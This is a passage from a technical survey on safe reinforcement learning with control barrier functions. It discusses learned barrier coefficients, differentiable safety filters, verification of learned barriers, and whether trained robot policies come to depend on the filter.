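| Action sets acceleration, one obstacle | 26.88 | 26.68 |
| Action sets the fourth derivative of position, one obstacle | 34.30 | 32.22 |
| Action sets acceleration, two obstacles | 62.26 | 40.63 |

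With one obstacle and direct control of acceleration, almost any valid coefficient works, and training lowers the cost by less than 1%. The gain is much larger with two obstacles, although the network was trained with only one. The researchers applied the network to each obstacle separately. The safety proof does not extend to this case, because two individually valid barriers can conflict.

In another test, tripling the trained coefficients, which loosens the filter, nearly doubled the cost, from 33.90 to 65.90, while halving them raised it to 37.85. A looser filter therefore does not always improve performance. The linear controller ignores the obstacle, so a filter that intervenes late probably has to force a sharper detour. With such a controller, minimizing cost can tighten the filter even if the cost includes no penalty for danger.

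### Decay rates in reinforcement learning

Dzhumageldyev and colleagues used Q-learning to train barrier coefficients. Their policy is a predictive controller that plans several steps ahead under a barrier constraint, so there is no separate network proposing actions for a filter to correct. $Q(s,a)$ is the lowest cost the controller predicts after action $a$ in state $s$, and training adjusts the controller's parameters until these predictions match the observed costs.

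This gives the decay rate $\gamma$ a different signal from a policy gradient. If the barrier constraint has the multiplier $\mu$, then for a plan of one step

$$\frac{\partial Q}{\partial \gamma} = -\mu\, h$$

because a looser constraint lowers the predicted cost. When a run turns out more expensive than predicted, the update raises $Q$ and so lowers $\gamma$, which tightens the constraint. When it turns out cheaper, the update loosens the constraint. The costs include a heavy charge for slack, so predicted violations are one thing that can make a run expensive.

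The researchers controlled the acceleration of a point in the plane. In the first task, the point had to go around one fixed obstacle, and the controller could plan only one step ahead. They chose this short horizon to start from a very poor policy. The total cost fell from 21,712 to 7,156 with an adjustable decay rate for each constraint and step, and from 21,892 to 6,627 when a neural network computed the rate from the state.

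Only the second result gives much evidence about learned barriers. In the first version, the learned reference rate and its weight hardly changed, and the improvement came mainly from training the controller's weights on the final state. In the second, the network lowered the decay rate near the obstacle, which slowed the point so that it could turn safely, and then raised the rate again. That version also trained the final-state weights, and the researchers did not test those weights with a fixed decay rate, so the barrier's contribution is uncertain.

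The second task added two moving obstacles and a horizon of six steps. The point collided with one of the obstacles before training. Training lowered the decay rate for that obstacle, so the point slowed earlier and passed safely. A recurrent network, which carries information from one predicted step to the next, reached a cost of 14,026 and needed about 170 fewer episodes than the ordinary network, which reached a cost of 15,194.

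The initial collision was possible because the controller can relax the barrier constraint with a slack variable in states where limited acceleration makes the constraint impossible to satisfy. Dzhumageldyev and colleagues state that guaranteeing the constraint can be satisfied at every step was outside the scope of their work. Their method learned safe behaviour in these tasks but did not keep the system safe during learning.

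They also describe an earlier method, closer to a safety layer, by Chriat and Sun (2023). It replaces $\alpha h$ with a neural network and trains that network together with a reinforcement learning policy, whose actions pass through a quadratic program. The program covers only the current step, so the agent can reach states where no action satisfies the constraint before the policy has learned to avoid them.

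### Learning the dynamics inside the constraint

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Emam, Notomista and colleagues (2021) kept both $h$ and $\alpha$ fixed and learned the disturbance instead. They fitted Gaussian processes to the difference between observed and expected motion. The Gaussian processes predict the disturbance and its uncertainty, and the filter assumes the worst disturbance within two standard deviations of the prediction.

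The Gaussian processes learn only from prediction errors. Reward trains the policy through the differentiable filter but does not train the disturbance estimate, so training does not encourage underestimating drift. The remaining guarantee is probabilistic. Two standard deviations cover about 95.5% of cases for one state variable in one state. With three variables and independent errors, all three bounds hold only about 87% of the time, and they must hold in many states during a run. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a similar method that tightens the barrier inequality with statistical bounds and requires less computation.

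Emam and colleagues trained policies with soft actor-critic and compared a differentiable filter with an ordinary one, using ten random seeds. They recorded no safety violations in either task. Differentiating the filter helped only slightly when a wheeled robot had to avoid round obstacles. In the other task, the policy controlled the fourth of five cars in a lane and had to avoid hitting either neighbour while accelerating as little as possible. Policies learned this task much faster with the differentiable filter, and the simplest version with an ordinary filter failed to learn a useful policy in several runs. The researchers attribute the difference to the filter's abrupt braking and acceleration, which a critic has trouble learning when the filter is treated as part of the environment.

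The car between two neighbours has two barriers and one action, as in the cart example. The filter includes a slack variable for cases where no action is safe. The distance barriers also needed a two-stage construction that Emam and colleagues used without a proof.

Their transfer experiment matters for any method that changes its filter during training. They tested trained wheeled-robot policies on 200 new obstacle layouts without retraining. The policy trained through the differentiable filter reached the goal in 17% of them, compared with 81% for a policy trained without obstacles or a filter. The filter-trained policy's critic had learned low values around the old obstacles, because the filter had always slowed or diverted the robot there.

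To avoid this, they computed the value of the next state as if the filter would not correct the next action, and the success rate rose to 63%. On a simulated quadcopter, the same change raised it from 52% to 69%. A critic's values can depend strongly on the filter used during training. When $\alpha$ changes together with the policy, the critic has to keep relearning them.

### Training through hundreds of barriers

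In *End-to-End Learning of Safe Optimal Feedback Control in High Dimensions*, Li, Kan and colleagues (2026) kept the filter's parameters fixed and trained only the policy, minimizing a known cost through known dynamics. Their largest problem had 100 quadcopters, with 1,200 state variables and 400 action components. Earlier methods of this kind typically handled at most 16 state variables.

The solver repeats a simple update until the result stops changing. Jacobian-free backpropagation then computes the gradient by differentiating only the last update. This avoids solving a linear system at every time step, but the gradient is no longer exact. For $\dot x = u$ at $x = 0.8$, the method's equations give a derivative of $0.5\,\zeta$ with respect to the proposal, where $\zeta$ is the solver's step size, between 0 and 1, but the exact value is 0. So the policy keeps receiving a signal across the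 boundary, much as it does with a straight-through gradient.

The shortcut would be a poor choice for training $\alpha$. It gives a derivative of 0.1 whether or not the filter intervenes, while the exact derivative is 0.2 when the filter intervenes and 0 otherwise. Training on reward could then loosen or tighten the filter based on states where $\alpha$ has no effect.

Of the four methods compared, only this one solved all six tasks. With 30 quadcopters, its peak main memory use was 1.6 gigabytes, compared with 6.4 for cvxpylayers, which failed to train at that size. On the smaller tasks that cvxpylayers solved, cvxpylayers brought the vehicles closer to their targets, so the approximate gradient reduces performance somewhat.

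Li and colleagues prove that training converges to a stationary point if, among other conditions, the constraint gradients are linearly independent in every state. One of their tasks has two action components and three obstacles, so it cannot meet this condition if each obstacle has its own barrier. The proof also does not cover filters whose coefficients change.

### Trained barriers and verified barriers

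Learning $h$ itself removes the most manual work but also carries the most risk. A training loss can penalize $h$ for classifying an unsafe state as safe, or for classifying a state as safe when no available action there satisfies the barrier condition. The loss covers only sampled states, so either error can remain elsewhere.

Suppose a network learns $h = d - 0.4\,v^2$ for the car, when the correct braking distance is $0.5\,v^2$. With $\alpha = 1$, the inequality becomes

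$$a \le \frac{h}{0.8\,v} - 1.25$$

At 2 metres per second, full braking satisfies the barrier condition as long as the learned $h$ is at least 0.4, so no error appears in a training set made up only of such states. But at the same speed and a distance of 1.8 metres, the learned $h$ is 0.2, so the filter counts the state as safe even though the car needs 2 metres to stop.

Verification must also cover the states between the samples. One way is to check the inequality on a grid and bound how much its margin can change between neighbouring points. If the inequality holds with a margin of 0.1 at every grid point, and the margin can change by at most 10 per unit of distance, then the inequality holds everywhere within 0.01 of a grid point. With 100 values per variable, a grid over the car's two variables has 10,000 points. A grid for a quadcopter with 12 variables would have $10^{24}$, so large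 systems require methods that use the structure of the network.

*Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (2025) and SEEV (2024) belong to this line of research. SEEV exactly verifies barriers built from networks of rectified linear units. *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021) pursues the harder aim of learning the barrier during reinforcement learning with no violations in training. A proof applies only to the weights that were checked, so in joint training every update to $h$ requires a new proof before the filter can use it.

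A designer can reduce this burden by keeping a verified limit fixed and letting a trained barrier only tighten it. In the system $\dot x = u$, the filter would enforce both $u \le 1 - x$ and $u \le c - x$, where $c$ is the learned position of the wall. If $c$ is wrongly 1.1, the verified limit still caps the action at 0.2 when $x = 0.8$. If $c$ is 0.9, the system just stays farther from the wall. Once $c$ exceeds 1, the trained limit is no longer active and its gradient is zero, so training on reward stops changing $c$. If the actuators are limited, no available action might satisfy both limits, and the filter would then have to drop the trained one.

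## Whether the policy learns safety or relies on the filter

A verified limit protects the system only while the filter is running. Without the filter, safety depends on the actions the policy outputs. The return earned during training is weak evidence of whether those actions are safe, because the filter corrects unsafe ones before they can do damage.

Reliance is the degree to which a trained policy's safety or performance depends on the filter's corrections. Researchers measure it by the number or size of the corrections, or by removing or replacing the filter and recording how safety and return change.

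### Measures that can disagree

Suppose a policy drives a car for 1,000 steps and makes one mistake. When the car is 4 metres from a wall and moving at 2 metres per second, the policy proposes full acceleration, which the filter reduces from 1 to 0. The filter intervenes in 0.1% of the steps, and the average correction per step is 0.001. Without that one correction, the car would have hit the wall.

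Even tiny corrections can also prevent a failure. Suppose the system $\dot x = u$ has the limit $x \le 1$, a filter enforces $u \le 5(1 - x)$, and the policy always proposes $u = 0.01$. The filter slows the system to a stop at 1, and no correction is ever larger than 0.01. Without the filter, the system passes the limit and reaches 2 about 100 seconds later.

A filter can also intervene at every step even though removing it would do no harm. If the policy for the two motors on one power supply always proposes (0.51, 0.5), the filter has to reduce the sum to the limit of 1 every time. But if the supply can deliver 1.05 and the designer set the limit at 1 as a precaution, the proposed actions are safe without the filter.

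Only a run with no filter interventions shows how the whole run would have gone without the filter, because it would have been identical. After even one intervention, the record no longer shows where the system would have gone on its own, and it might have reached states that the policy never encountered in training.

Running the policy without the filter directly tests whether it has learned to act safely, but only for the starting states and disturbances in the test. If 500 independent runs without the filter produce no violations, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 0.6% at 95% confidence. If a violation could break the machine, the tests should be run in a simulator. The results should list safety and return separately, because a policy may get a higher return without the filter by breaking the limits.

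Replacing the filter shows whether the policy depends on the particular way the training filter corrects its proposals. In an earlier example, an action $a$ had the value $-[(a_1-1)^2 + 9(a_2-1)^2]$, the limit was $a_1 + a_2 \le 1$, and the best safe action was (0.1, 0.9). The three proposals below all project to that action. The table gives their values under the training filter, under three replacements and with no filter.

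| Proposed action | Training filter | Limit tightened to 0.8 | Unsafe proposals scaled towards (0, 0) | Unsafe proposals replaced by (0, 0) | No filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.9) | −0.90 | −1.36 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| (0.6, 1.4) | −0.90 | −1.36 | −1.30 | −10.00 | −1.60, unsafe |
| (2.6, 3.4) | −0.90 | −1.36 | −2.01 | −10.00 | −54.40, unsafe |

Tightening the limit lowers the performance of all three policies equally, so a test with a slightly stricter projection would not detect reliance on the filter. Tests with the other replacement filters do detect it. The size of the correction predicts how much performance drops when the new filter scales the policy's proposed actions, but not when it replaces them with a fixed action.

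### What the return leaves open

All three proposals earn −0.9 during training, so a policy trained without a penalty can learn to rely on the filter. Whether it does depends on the task, the network and the noise.

Because a network shares weights across states, what the policy learns in some states can make it safe in others or leave it reliant on the filter there. Suppose the policy for $\dot x = u$ has learned to move towards a goal $g$ by proposing $u = g - x$. With the goal at 0.5, it proposes −0.45 at $x = 0.95$, which is safe even if the policy never visited that state. With the goal at 1.5, beyond the limit, it proposes 0.55 at the same state, but the filter allows only 0.25. With this goal, the filter doesn't intervene below $x = 0.875$, so the policy can learn the rule entirely from uncorrected steps and still need the filter near the limit.

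A goal well inside the safe set therefore makes safe proposals more likely, but exploration noise can undo this. Suppose the action is a single number, the filter caps it at 1, and the return is the negative squared distance from the best action, 0.5. A Gaussian policy with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1 gets an average return of −0.59. With the same standard deviation, the best mean is about 2.13, which gives −0.24. The filter turns every proposal above 1 into 1, which returns −0.25, whereas a very low proposal can return far less. The policy therefore does better with its mean above the limit, where the filter removes most of the noise.

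If the designer then switches off the noise and the filter, the policy executes 2.13, more than twice the limit. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the best mean is 0.5, which is within the limit. The amount of noise during training can therefore determine whether a policy relies on the filter, even if the task gives it no reason to approach the limit.

Markgraf and colleagues' balancing tasks also show that a policy can still rely on the filter when its goal lies inside the safe set. The researchers centred the safe sets for the pendulum and the quadrotor on the equilibrium that the policy had to reach. With the filter in the environment and no penalty, TD3's policy almost never triggered the filter on the pendulum, but triggered it about 194 times per episode on the quadrotor. A2C's policy triggered it about 170 times per episode on the same pendulum.

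A2C also earned a far lower return than TD3 there, so its policy probably hadn't learned to balance and instead spent the episode pushing against the edge of the safe set. On the quadrotor, a penalty removed most interventions and slightly raised the return, so good performance didn't require them. Neither intervention count measures what would have happened without the filter.

### A quadrotor with and without its filter

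In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) removed the filter after training. Their simulated quadrotor had to fly a figure-eight in five seconds, earning up to 1 point at each of 250 steps for staying close to the path. The position limits were 5% tighter than the path, so following it perfectly would have broken them. The policy, trained with PPO, set the thrust of the four rotors, and a predictive filter planned 20 steps ahead.

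Three changes to training were tested in every combination, with $\alpha = 1$. The filter corrected each action while PPO recorded the action the policy had proposed, the reward was reduced by $\alpha$ times the squared length of the correction, and each episode started in a state from which the filter could find a safe plan. Using all three gave the highest return and the fewest violations during training. The safe starting states alone improved convergence considerably, so not all of the gain comes from the filter.

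They then compared the full combination, at four values of $\alpha$, with ordinary training that applied a constant penalty $\beta$ for each step with a violation. They trained each variant five times and tested it from 100 starting states.

| Training | Penalty | Return with filter | Return without filter | Steps with violations in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without filter | $\beta = 0$ | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
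| Without filter | $\beta = 0.01$ | 208.3 | 229.0 | 78.0% |
| Without filter | $\beta = 0.1$ | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
| Without filter | $\beta = 1$ | 199.1 | 206.8 | 74.5% |
| With filter | $\alpha = 0.1$ | 212.6 | 11.2 | 0.23% |
| With filter | $\alpha = 1$ | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| With filter | $\alpha = 10$ | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |
| With filter | $\alpha = 100$ | 202.4 | 202.3 | 0.22% |

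The policy at $\alpha = 1$ had the highest return with the filter but was almost useless without it, scoring 31.2 compared with 210.7 for the policy at $\alpha = 10$. This gap can't be seen in the filtered returns, where the two policies differ by only 3.4 points, well within the spread of about 14.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues argue, in line with the earlier analysis of penalties, that an optimal policy would never propose an action that the filter corrects. Yet the policies trained with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$ evidently did depend on corrections, so an argument about the optimal policy is a poor guide to the one that training produces. The experiment doesn't test how a policy trained with the filter but no penalty performs once the filter is removed. The trend suggests that it would do no better than the policy trained with $\alpha = 0.1$.

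At $\alpha = 10$, the policy had largely learned to fly without the filter, but it still failed on some flights. Its returns had a spread of 50 points without the filter, compared with 14 with it. Since no flight can earn more than 250, some must have scored far below 210. Larger penalties reduced the number of constraint violations once the filter was removed, but every variant still had some, so even the policy at $\alpha = 10$ had not learned to fly safely.

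The policies trained without a filter lost return when the researchers added one. At $\beta = 0$, it fell from 222.1 to 200.2. These policies had learned to follow a path that lies partly outside the limits, and the filter kept pulling them back inside. Walter and colleagues warn that such a policy can fail outright if it never learned a safe alternative.

The conflict between policy and filter can also make the motors chatter, so Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured how quickly the executed actions changed. With the filter on, the rate was 16.4 for ordinary training without a penalty, 7.5 for filtered training at $\alpha = 1$ and 3.8 at $\alpha = 10$. But training without a filter and with a constant penalty of $\beta = 1$ gave an even lower rate of 3.2, so smooth flight does not prove that a policy has learned the filter's behaviour.

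Each training step in simulation took about five times as long with the filter. But in the comparison of combinations, ordinary training needed 2.5 times as many steps as training with the filter to pass a return of 200. Needing fewer steps matters more when each step takes place on a real machine.

The researchers flew each policy on a real Crazyflie, a palm-sized quadrotor, five times around a similar figure-eight with the filter on. Filtered training at $\alpha = 1$ gave a return of 316.1 out of 375, compared with 263.5 for ordinary training with no penalty and 311.7 with $\beta = 1$. Its return was 1.4% higher than the better baseline's, and its actions changed 39% faster. At $\alpha = 10$, the actions changed only 7% faster, but the return was 305.5, below that baseline.

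These flights do not isolate the benefit of proportional penalties, although Markgraf and colleagues cite them as confirming it. The policies trained with the filter also had safe starting states, and the researchers flew no policy trained with the filter and either no penalty or a constant penalty per correction. They report no flights without the filter, so the evidence on whether the policies rely on it comes only from the simulation.

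### Moving the corrections into the policy

In *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019) add the filter's past corrections to the policy's proposal instead of penalizing them. In the running example, the policy first proposes (1, 1), and the filter corrects it by (−0.5, −0.5). From the next training round on, the controller adds that correction before the filter acts, so the same network output becomes the safe proposal (0.5, 0.5).

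If the policy network's output then moves to (1.2, 1), the combined proposal is (0.7, 0.5). The filter changes it by a further (−0.1, −0.1), so the stored change becomes (−0.6, −0.6). Every update therefore starts from the action that the system last executed rather than from an unsafe proposal.

Doing this exactly would require the controller to keep every earlier policy network and solve one quadratic program for each. Cheng and colleagues instead train a second network to predict the sum of past changes from the state. With this approximation, their theoretical bound on how much an update can reduce performance no longer holds. The safety guarantee is unaffected because a barrier-function filter still checks the combined proposal at the end.

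In one test of the method, a pendulum had to stay within 1 radian of upright, and the model's values for its mass and length were both 40% too large. With either TRPO or DDPG, the pendulum never left the safe region during training. In a representative trial, the first policy kept the pendulum near the edge of that region with the filter's help. By the last round, the filter was inactive and the pendulum stayed upright.

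For that trial, removing the filter would have changed nothing. But the paper's main text doesn't give the number of interventions over all trials or any test without the filter. Its claim that corrections quickly fall to zero is based on examples like this one. In the paper's other task, a car follows others in traffic. The car had no collisions while the filter was on, but DDPG did not find a good policy. The filter can keep a system safe even when learning fails, and in that case there is little reason to expect the policy to be safe without it.

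The result also depends on which parts are removed. Without the final filter, the controller still has the network that predicts past changes, but if that network is removed too, the policy network might propose (1, 1) again. The corrections now come from a network that imitates the past output of a quadratic program. The quadratic program enforces a constraint and comes with a guarantee, which the network lacks.

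*CBF-RL* describes a training method designed for policies that will run without a filter. During training in simulation, a barrier-function filter corrects the policy's actions, and an extra reward term favours proposed actions that already satisfy the barrier condition. In an ablation, policies trained with only the filter did much worse when it was removed, while policies trained with both the filter and the reward term still reached the goal. This agrees with the quadrotor results at low $\alpha$, where training with the filter did not teach the policy to do without it.

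The researchers also ran their policies on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot, which avoided obstacles and climbed stairs with no filter running. They prove that a controller satisfying the continuous-time barrier condition stays nearly safe in a simulator with small time steps. But the proof concerns the filtered actions. Without the filter, the network's actions may violate the condition, so the evidence that the robot is safe comes from the tests.

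### When reliance is acceptable

If a verified filter is always present, the system is safe whatever the policy proposes, so there is no safety reason to test the policy without the filter. Oh and colleagues see this as a separation between safety and performance. They add that filtering often speeds up learning because the policy wastes no time on unsafe exploration, although the gain was smaller when the task was driving to a fixed goal than when it was driving in a circle.

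Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also don't consider it a problem for a policy to depend on the filter as long as the filter stays on, and they warn against removing it even after training with a penalty. The policy with their highest return with the filter on could barely fly without it. To get a policy that didn't depend on the filter, they would have had to choose a larger penalty, and such penalties lowered the return considerably on some other tasks.

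A policy can also do some of both, keeping the filter but learning not to trigger it needlessly. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes robots that compete in a touchdown game with the same filter in training and in use. The policy experiences the results of each intervention and learns tactics that avoid unnecessary ones. The filter searches for a nearby action that a learned safety critic accepts, and switches to a learned fallback policy if it finds none. This filter only approximates a perfect one, so the assumption that the filter is verified does not strictly hold here.

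The premise is generally hard to meet on hardware. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured errors of up to 0.1267 in their model's predictions for the real Crazyflie, but they designed the filter for errors up to 0.0515 because they treated the largest ones as outliers. They also let the filter exceed its limits, with a penalty, when it could not find a safe plan. Both choices are sensible in practice, but they mean the filter could not guarantee safety against every error the researchers had already seen.

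Model error does more damage when the policy relies on the filter, because the policy then operates at the edge of the safe set, and the error puts that edge in the wrong place. In the earlier example, the filter enforces $u \le 5(1-x)$ but its model omits a drift of 0.1. The policy whose goal is 1.5 settles at 1.02, past the limit. The policy whose goal is 0.5 settles at 0.6, so the filter's error never affects it.

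A filter can also fail briefly, for example when its solver takes too long. At $x = 0.95$, the policy with the goal at 1.5 proposes 0.55. If that proposal reaches the original system, without the drift, for one step of 0.1 seconds, $x$ rises to 1.005, which breaks the limit. With the goal at 0.5, the same failure would lower $x$ to 0.905.

Suppose the filter fails at random on one step in 10,000. A policy whose proposals are always unsafe then executes an unsafe action about once every 10,000 steps. If only one proposal in 100 is unsafe, this happens about once every million steps. In practice, filter failures and unsafe proposals are not independent, since a predictive filter is probably most likely to fail to find a plan when the system is near its limits, where the policy is also most likely to propose something unsafe. The number of interventions over a whole episode can therefore overstate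 how safely the policy would act when the filter fails.

Some robots cannot run the filter. *CBF-RL* notes that humanoids have little spare computing power and only noisy estimates of their own state, which a filter would need at every step. Even with the filter running, a change of surroundings can cause trouble, as it did when Emam and colleagues moved a robot to new obstacle layouts.
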